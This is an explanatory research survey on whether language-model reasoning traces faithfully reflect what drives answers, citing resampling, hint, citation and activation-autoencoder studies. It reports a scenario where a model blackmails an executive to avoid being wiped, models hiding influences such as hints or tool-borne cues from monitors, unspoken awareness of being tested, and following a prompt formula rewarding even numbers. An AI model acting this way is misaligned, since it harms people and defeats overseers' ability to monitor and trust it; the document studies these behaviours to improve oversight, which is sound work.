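A trace may also give the model's reason for an answer, or the source of a fact. In the chair problem, the model might finish with "I choose A because its total is lower". Deleting this sentence wouldn't change the answer, because the totals are still in the text. But the sentence is probably accurate, since raising A's price by £1 a chair would make B cheaper and should lead the model to choose B. Changing the facts behind a stated reason can therefore give evidence that it is accurate, even when deleting it has no effect on the answer.

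### A stated motive for blackmail

Macar and colleagues also applied the removal test to a model's decision to blackmail someone. They used a scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the chief technology officer, plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. In some runs, Alex threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. The traces from these runs may include statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive.

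Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six outcomes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled the sentences by type, such as self-preservation, finding leverage over someone, or making a plan.

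Replacing a sentence a single time had roughly the same effect whatever the sentence's type, but the model may have restated the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured resilience, the number of rounds of replacement through which an idea persists. In each round, the model writes a new continuation from just before the sentence, and a program finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea counts as having returned, and the next round starts from that point. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, about one to four rounds.

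This procedure also yields continuations in which the thought never returns. A stricter measure of importance, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, compares only these continuations with those that keep the original sentence:

importance = Σ *p*′ log(*p*′ / *p*)

Here *p* is the share of continuations with a given outcome when the sentence is present, *p*′ is the share when its content is absent, and the sum covers all six outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and for self-preservation sentences it was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were just two outcomes and blackmail had a 50% chance, a value of 0.001 would mean the blackmail rate moved by about 2 percentage points, and 0.003 by about 4. A fall from 50% to 20% would give 0.19.

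Sentences that made plans or identified leverage scored higher. Inserting more self-preservation sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

The high score for plans partly results from how it is measured. A continuation that never mentions a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely end in a threat to Kyle, so removing the plan's content nearly guarantees a different outcome. The low score for self-preservation is more informative. GPT-4.1-mini had to label any plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation, so that category probably includes some sentences that do affect the outcome, which would raise its score.

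Survival could still be a motive. The emails still mention the planned wipe after the sentence is removed, and the prompt also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and acknowledge that tests of the text may miss what happens inside the model.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal causes of such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, such as "desperate" or "calm". To get a steering direction for each emotion, they averaged its activations and subtracted the average across all emotions. The Decoder reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs in a similar scenario. Steering towards despair raised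 that rate, and steering towards calm lowered it.

An internal response to the threatened wipe could therefore contribute to blackmail even if sentences about survival don't. But Macar and colleagues tested different models, and desperation is not the same as a goal of surviving. Steering also shows that a state can affect the decision, but not that it does so in ordinary runs.

### Reasons that vary with a name

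In the blackmail traces, the most obvious reason had little effect. Macar and colleagues found more influential reasons when Qwen3-8B screened applicants for a mid-level IT job. They used prompts compiled by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks that show the same résumé under names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They chose eight prompts on which the model's decisions varied, favouring an interview 46% of the time on average. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. Because one continuation is too few to score a single sentence, they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged the change in the interview rate.

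Some reasons shifted the decision consistently. Describing the candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely, and in many cases so did mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but had a very small effect, because the earlier text has already determined the outcome.

The name affected how often these reasons appeared. Sentences favouring an interview tended to be more common for Black women than for White men, although the correlation was weak (0.25). A stated reason can therefore influence a decision without fully explaining it, because the name affects which reasons the model writes and the trace almost never mentions the name.

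In a separate regression, the sentences that appeared in a trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. This figure is probably less reliable than the resampled effects. The regression doesn't use resampling, so it can attribute an effect to sentences that merely accompany a decision, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

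### When a reason is a summary

One could object that "My primary goal is survival" summarises something that already affects many other steps. The planned wipe might influence which emails the model examines, which options it considers and when it stops looking for alternatives. Removing one sentence would then leave most of that effect, just as deleting "I choose A because its total is lower" leaves the totals in place.

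Influences can spread through a trace in this way. Macar and colleagues took traces written with a hint and pasted longer and longer openings of them under the same questions without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no large jump at any one sentence. These traces never mentioned the hint, but an influence that a trace does mention could spread the same way.

The stricter importance measure only partly answers this objection. It excludes later repetitions of the thought but keeps the emails and everything the model wrote before the sentence. It may also miss later sentences that reflect the motive without stating it.

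But the objection doesn't show that the stated reason is accurate, because removing a false rationalisation would also have no effect. A researcher could tell the two apart by changing the situation, for example by having the emails say that Alex will keep running. If threats and statements about survival both became rarer, the statements would be useful evidence of the motive even if they didn't cause the threats.

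There is some evidence that how well a trace matches the model's internal state is largely separate from how much it affects the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) measured how well the concepts in a trace matched a model's internal features, and how much the trace changed the answer. For the small model Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics, 56% of the traces with an above-median match also had an above-median effect, compared with 44% of the other traces. On easy science questions, the figures were 52% and 48%. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) used activation patching and also found cases where a plausible trace had almost no specific effect on the answer.

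### Three questions about a source

Suppose the chair trace includes the line "B's quote lists delivery at £210". A reader might ask whether the quote gives that figure (support), whether the model took the figure from the quote (use), and whether the model's answer would change without the quote (dependence). These questions can have different answers.

If an earlier message also mentions the £210 charge, the model can use the figure from the quote without depending on the quote, so deleting it won't change the answer.

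*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about cited passages that support a model's statement but that the model didn't use to produce it. Wallat and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt for the model to use and cite. A model asked for the capital of Germany may already know that it is Berlin and then cite a passage that happens to agree. They call this post-rationalisation, and they call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause it.

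An agent can also depend on a document that doesn't support its answer. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) describe a search agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first passage it found didn't mention a party, but identified the governor as Linda Lingle, which the agent needed for its next search. In each of 23,322 cases, they deleted one document an agent had read and replayed the rest of the run. In 35.7% of cases, the document helped the agent even though it didn't improve the answer of a model that saw only the question and that document. "Helped" includes leading to a better next search or a shorter run, so not all of these documents changed the final answer.

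### What attracts a citation

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to cite sources. They had the model answer real user questions, copied a few words from each answer into a passage that didn't support that answer, and asked again. The model then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was random.

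In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a control without planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

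This happened with 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control mattered most when the planted words went into a passage that the model had already cited for another claim. The model cited these passages again in 79% to 90% of cases, but it also cited all of them when nothing was planted, so the high rate alone doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for the same kind of passage, without a control.

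Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations followed the planted words about as often as the original model's did, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 percentage points or more. This result fits the argument that rewarding correct answers does not encourage accurate reports of how a model reached them.

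However, the planting test can show what leads the model to cite a source without showing where the answer came from. The model may have used the Ledger article and then chosen a citation by matching words. It may also have already known the answer when the citation stayed in place.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to find what made Llama 3.1 8B start a citation. They asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it either a relevant one-sentence document or an unrelated one. An important signal came from the word "Uganda" in the question. Its activation was different when the word had also appeared in the document, and copying that activation between runs could restore or disrupt the citation.

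The activation at the answer token was not one of the strongest influences on the citation, as it should have been if the model cited a document because it had used that document to find the answer. Van Dort and Heuss also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by making the components they had identified 20% stronger. They conclude that citing can run in parallel to answering. The evidence comes from one small model and very simple documents, where matching a name may be all the task requires.

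### Replacing the cited fact

A more direct way to test whether a model used the retrieved passages is to change a fact in them. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took an answer that contained a value such as a date, replaced that value throughout the passages, and asked again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it repeated the old one.

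Across five Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory by this definition. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, about the same share as for other claims. A citation was therefore almost no evidence that the model had used the passages.

These percentages depend on how implausible the replacement is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. The test shows which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree. In ordinary use the two usually agree, and the model may draw on both. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model reported the altered date, gave the one it remembered, and objected to the source. Abbas and colleagues did not count these cases as claims from memory.

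Systems that verify citations usually check only whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues found that a standard automatic check did no better than chance at distinguishing claims the model made from memory from its other claims. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. That explanation works well for ordinary use, where a passage can support a claim whether or not the model used it. But in the experiment no passage contained the old date, so a good support check should have detected the mismatch. The automatic check apparently failed to detect the changed dates.

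#### Asking the model for its source

A user could instead ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this question. A model caches numbers for each earlier token that later tokens can attend to, so researchers can change what it has stored about a document after it answers but before it reports its source.

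Removing or replacing the document's part of the cache never changed the report. Afendulev and colleagues then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer, such as "Paris", but different documents. When they copied the cache for the question and answer from one run into the other, the report always changed to match the run the cache came from. The model's report therefore depends on information it stored while answering, not on rereading the document.

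The report could still be inaccurate, because the stored information might indicate only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report before any change, so their success rates don't measure how often such reports are right.

### Sources and reasoning traces

Few experiments on citations examine reasoning traces. Most used models that answered directly, and Afendulev and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen models. A trace complicates these experiments because a document can affect the trace, which then affects the answer.

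Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, separated these two stages. They made two versions of the evidence for each question, for example with different birthplaces for Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote a trace from one version and then answered with the other version in the prompt. In the continuation setting, the answer came directly after the trace in the model's own reasoning. In the other setting, a separate request supplied the trace as ordinary text, followed by the evidence. The table gives the share of answers that followed the current evidence, on two sets of questions that require combining facts.

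| Model | HotpotQA, continuation | HotpotQA, separate request | MuSiQue, continuation | MuSiQue, separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | 24% | 78% | 12% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14% | 74% | 10% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 60% | 11% | 41% |

Across all the models tested with continuation, 66% to 87% of answers repeated the trace's outdated conclusion. In two of the three models in the table, most of the difference between the settings came from the order of the trace and the evidence. An answer written straight after a trace usually follows the trace's conclusion, even if the evidence now contradicts it.

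Removing a document just before the answer underestimates its influence, because the model has already read the document and written its trace. For Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, removing all the evidence at this stage changed 24% of answers, while removing the trace changed 45%. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed all but the useful passages. Doing this just before the answer raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MuSiQue from 35.0% to 39.5%, while doing it before the model wrote its trace raised accuracy to 47.0%. To find out whether an answer depends on a source cited in a trace, a researcher has to remove the source before the model writes the trace.

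*DataTrace* (2026) studies agents that look for the root cause of faults in data systems. As soon as an agent found an important piece of evidence, the experiment replaced it with a notice that access was restricted. This changed the diagnosis in only a modest share of cases, perhaps because the agent could find the same information elsewhere. The experiment did not include repeated runs without the replacement, so some of the changes may be due to chance. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) edited the evidence instead of withholding it. Its agent responded correctly to 69% of edits that should have changed the answer, and kept its answer after 92% of paraphrases.

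In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of attributions inside a trace. They gave models questions that included a user's suggested answer and asked them to end with a line naming what they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs.

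Most of the eleven frontier models tested seldom credited a suggestion. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that influenced its answer, but also 65% of those that didn't, so its acknowledgements were almost worthless as evidence of influence (a likelihood ratio of 1.1). GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%, a ratio of 2.4. These figures measure whether the answer depended on the suggestion, so a suggestion that only reinforced an answer the model would have given anyway counts as non-influential, even though the model may have used it.

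Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its trace. On new questions, the model acknowledged 80% of the influential suggestions and 32% of the others in its traces, but it still credited almost none in its final lines. When they trained the final line instead, the model credited 86% of the influential suggestions there and 14% of the others. But the trace often contained a draft of this line, and the final version contradicted the draft in 26% of these cases, up from 2% before training.

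## What traces leave out

Zhou and colleagues could tell when a model failed to acknowledge a suggestion because they had put it in the prompt themselves. In ordinary use, nobody has a list of what influenced an answer. Researchers therefore add known influences to prompts, compare answers that should be consistent, or look for influences in the model's activations.

Researchers need different tests for the influences a trace mentions and those it omits. If a trace lists a professor's opinion as a reason for the answer, a researcher can delete the opinion from the prompt and see whether the answer changes. But when the trace mentions no influence, the researcher has no obvious candidate to delete.

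It is uncertain whether traces are more likely to mention influences that have a larger effect inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) used activation patching to measure how much an appeal to authority in the prompt affected the answer. Across 30 traces, the correlation between this effect and whether the trace acknowledged the appeal was 0.006. In the nine traces where the appeal had changed the answer, the correlation was 0.58, but a correlation that large could arise by chance in such a small sample.

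### Planted hints

The standard test comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed the answer, another model judged whether the trace mentioned the hint and relied on it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced it and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on twelve open-weight models.

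Young used 498 questions and counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong option the hint pointed to. Overall, models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints in their traces, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. The table shows the results for five kinds of hint under two methods of judging the traces.

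| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, with keyword search and three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
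| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking rules. The second method, a keyword search, doesn't support this, because in its results the professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint. The search counted any phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 counted a trace only if it judged that the trace depended on the hint. Many traces probably mention the professor and then give a separate argument for the same option. A monitor reading such a trace would learn that the hint was there, but not that it decided the answer.

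DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its original score. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the difference. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post about a replication at Redwood Research, suggests that the choice of judge model also contributed. When Claude 3 Opus judged R1's traces, the score was close to the original, but Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgements of the hints in the same traces.

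One of the disputed traces concerns a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. The prompt included what looked like leaked grading code that accepted option B, seeking a court-appointed guardian. R1's trace contained a long argument for option C, letting her refuse, but repeatedly returned to the code. The trace concluded with C, but R1 then answered B and gave a justification that didn't mention the code. Opus 4.8 classified this as an acknowledged hint, and Claude 3 Opus did not.

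Final answers often leave out what the trace mentions. Young's keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer omits most of the trace anyway.

#### Newer models and correct hints

Anthropic had reported that several Claude models rarely used hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. In the Redwood replication, all thirty models tested, including ten Claude models, still followed some hints. GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints more often than most, yet rarely acknowledged them. However, the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models provide only summaries of their reasoning, which may have omitted acknowledgements that were in the full traces.

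All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some missing acknowledgments of correct hints were not real omissions, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may solve it on a second attempt without using the hint. Excluding questions that a model sometimes solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap may arise because a model can usually find a sound argument for a correct option and justify its answer without mentioning the hint.

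#### What silence is worth

Young's results give a rough idea of how often a hint changes the answer when the trace doesn't credit it. The five kinds of hint in the table changed 10,276 of 29,880 answers, or 34%. If traces credited only hints that had changed the answer, then the hint had also changed the answer in 14% of the traces that didn't credit it. This figure is useful for monitoring only if we know that the prompt contains a hint of this kind and how often such hints change answers, and we know neither when the influence is unknown.

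### Cues that come from a tool

Hint tests usually put the hint in the user's message, but agents also take in emails, files and web pages through tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the source makes a difference. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also sees evidence of the user's politics. The evidence is either a direct summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result.

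Gema and colleagues counted how many answers followed the user's preference, and how many of the corresponding traces stated a decision to tailor the answer. They combined the two into a rate of unrecorded adoption:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace states the decision)

If half of the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces state the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%.

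All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Unrecorded adoption was also higher for tool cues in every model, by 3 to 21 points. The increase was small for OLMo, despite its large gap in stated decisions, because it seldom followed tool cues.

Models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Gema and colleagues checked eleven models, and each could identify the preference in more than 80% of cases, so an inability to infer it doesn't fully explain the difference.

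Instructions didn't reliably help. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption of cues in the user's message rose. Telling models that a monitor would review their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

The study counts a trace as disclosure only if it states a decision to tailor the answer. A trace that notes the user's politics and then argues for the matching position still counts as nondisclosure. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from hint tests. The researchers also wrote the tool call that searched the user's email, and a model that had chosen to make that search itself might describe the result differently.

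When GPT-5.6 Luna was used as a monitor to detect tailored answers, it had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73 with both the trace and the answer. The trace added 0.01 to 0.02 to its score for cues in the user's message, but made no measurable difference for tool cues. For a weaker monitor, GPT-4o mini, the trace added 0.02 to 0.03 in both settings. Most of the evidence of tailoring was therefore in the answer.

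### Contradictions without a planted hint

Planted hints are artificial, so they don't show how often omissions occur in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, instead asked yes-or-no questions in pairs, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. If a model answers "No" to both, it has contradicted itself, and at least one of its arguments must be wrong.

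For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In one trace, the model correctly explained that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model still answered "No" in 126 of 200 runs. In one trace for this second question, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

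Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions, ten times for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across similar questions, its answers leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one where this lean favoured the wrong answer.

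GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%, compared with 0.37% (about 18 pairs) for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. With a larger budget, Claude sometimes invented facts to answer questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the model first leans towards "Yes" or "No" and then finds an argument for that answer. Probes could partly detect this lean before the reasoning began. But rewording a question might also change which facts the model recalls, and therefore its answer. In that case, each trace might accurately report the facts behind its answer, even though the two answers conflict. The researchers acknowledge that they have not settled which explanation is right.

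R1's 0.37% on the paired test is much lower than the rates from hint tests, partly because the figures have different denominators. Hint tests measure the share of influenced answers whose traces omit the hint. In Young's study, hints changed about 41% of R1's answers, and a quarter of those traces didn't acknowledge the hint, or roughly 10% of all runs with a hint. That is still far above 0.37%, which is expected because researchers choose hints that are likely to influence answers. The paired test can also miss real omissions, because it only detects a bias strong enough to make a model contradict itself consistently.

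### How a hint can act without a mention

A trace that doesn't mention a hint may still contain the hint's effects. Macar and colleagues found this when they took text written with a hint and pasted it under the same question with the hint removed.

The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. It answered each MMLU question 100 times with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they chose one trace that ended on the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

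The model finished the reasoning 100 times from each pasted opening, which ranged from the first sentence to the whole trace. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so any remaining influence from it had to come through the pasted text.

The share of hinted answers typically rose gradually as the pasted text got longer. Macar and colleagues conclude from this that the hint slightly biases many decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack, rather than producing one obviously bad step. The bias must have been fairly subtle, because the model without the hint didn't immediately reject the pasted reasoning.

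The rising curve alone does not show that there was a hint. The researchers had selected traces that ended on the hinted answer, and any trace whose reasoning leads to a particular answer should make that answer more likely when pasted under the question. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint might produce a similar curve.

The hint also changed the visible text. Across all the traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. The smoother reasoning could partly be an effect of the professor's opinion, but a reader might take it as a sign that the question was easy or the model was confident. Detecting the effect requires comparing many traces with and without the hint, because a reader can't tell from a single trace how often the model would otherwise have written "Wait".

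*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models may omit a hint because mentioning it serves no purpose. Sentences in a trace generally help the model with the task, but a sentence about the professor may not. On this account, a model can omit a hint without trying to hide anything.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds that most safety analyses may not need a record of every influence. It suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for work that requires memory or planning. This is a reasonable defence of using traces to detect complicated plans, but it is less helpful for simple influences, such as a professor's opinion, that a model can absorb without writing anything out.

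### Translating activations into text

A model's activations may still contain evidence of an influence that its reasoning trace omits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for turning an activation into a readable description. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

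A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the original activation. The researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. They measure accuracy by

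variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of the model's internal activity suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer rather than the tool's. Another method, which traces how internal features affect one another, supported this account.

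#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random points in Claude's response, and a second model checked whether any of them indicated that Claude was aware of being tested.

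Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the method's descriptions indicated that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

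The researchers allowed roughly 4% for false alarms and found awareness above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these, Claude never expressed suspicion in its text.

The method can also miss suspicions that Claude writes down. In the blackmail scenario, it detected awareness less often than a text search did. The written suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, so 50 random points could easily miss it. Even descriptions of tokens right next to the suspicion didn't indicate awareness.

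#### Checks on the result

Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, the researchers changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the measure changed as expected. One such check compared evaluations with real use.

In another experiment, the researchers steered Claude towards or away from awareness of being tested, and the measure rose and fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker support than it appears, because they added the steering direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The verbaliser's descriptions might mention tests because the researchers had added that concept to the activations, whether or not Claude believed it was being tested.

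They also rewrote the prompts for eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question in exam format became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise. This is better evidence because it changes only what Claude reads. However, the rewriting also removes the exam format, and the verbaliser might be responding to that format without Claude suspecting a test.

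Together, the checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they don't show that Claude suspected a test in exactly 26% of the SWE-bench problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it is arbitrary to flag a transcript if any of 50 descriptions indicates awareness. Checking more points would generally raise the figure.

A separate experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a formula in the prompt that rewarded even ones. Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction. But Claude's original behaviour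 depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

#### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text Claude is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods.

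*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. When one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave several other names. Even so, another model could use the descriptions to pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

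This test would count an accurate report of an unspoken suspicion as unsupported, because the suspicion isn't in the source text. So these figures don't mean that at least three-quarters of the claims about a model's thinking are false. But the invented names show that the verbaliser can produce confident claims without good evidence, and a false claim about a suspicion is much harder to detect than a false name.

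More training may not solve this. In three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. If better reconstruction required more truthful descriptions, one might expect unsupported or false claims to decline, but neither study found a decline.

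Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test of whether a description is true. A description succeeds if it lets the reconstructor identify the activation, even if it misrepresents what the activation does. They compare this to reasoning traces, which can be useful to the model without accurately describing its computation.

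#### Whether the descriptions reveal a hint's influence

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on an omission like those in the hint tests. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 questions with a black square next to the correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to decide whether the square had caused the error, based on a description of the activation at that square.

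The judge's performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of the autoencoder's training. It also didn't improve when the researchers gave the verbaliser activations from more layers and earlier tokens, although these changes helped on most of their other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the square. A description might therefore show that the model noticed a hint, but researchers would still have to rerun the model without the hint to find out whether it changed the answer.

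## Whether monitors should read traces selectively

Researchers can test whether a hint mattered by rerunning the model without it, but a monitor that checks thousands of traces a day rarely can, so it has to judge how reliable each trace is from the text alone. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* calls for methods that separate the steps a model relies on from the narration it produces after settling on an answer. A monitor with such methods could read selectively, giving each feature of a trace only as much weight as tests support.

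Psychologists tested whether people's remarks while thinking aloud reflected their actual thinking by sorting each remark by type of mental operation and checking it against an independent record of what the person did. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes this method and proposes applying it to models, for example by changing the outcome of a verification step and observing whether the answer changes. In the paper's data, verification correlated with correct answers, while logical coherence appeared in almost every trace whether or not the answer was right. Coherence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is weak grounds for trusting a trace.

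### What a selective monitor needs

A selective monitor first has to find the features. Searching for words like "Wait" takes little compute but turns up many passages where the model doesn't change course, so researchers often use a second model as a judge. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label backtracking, and so did Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

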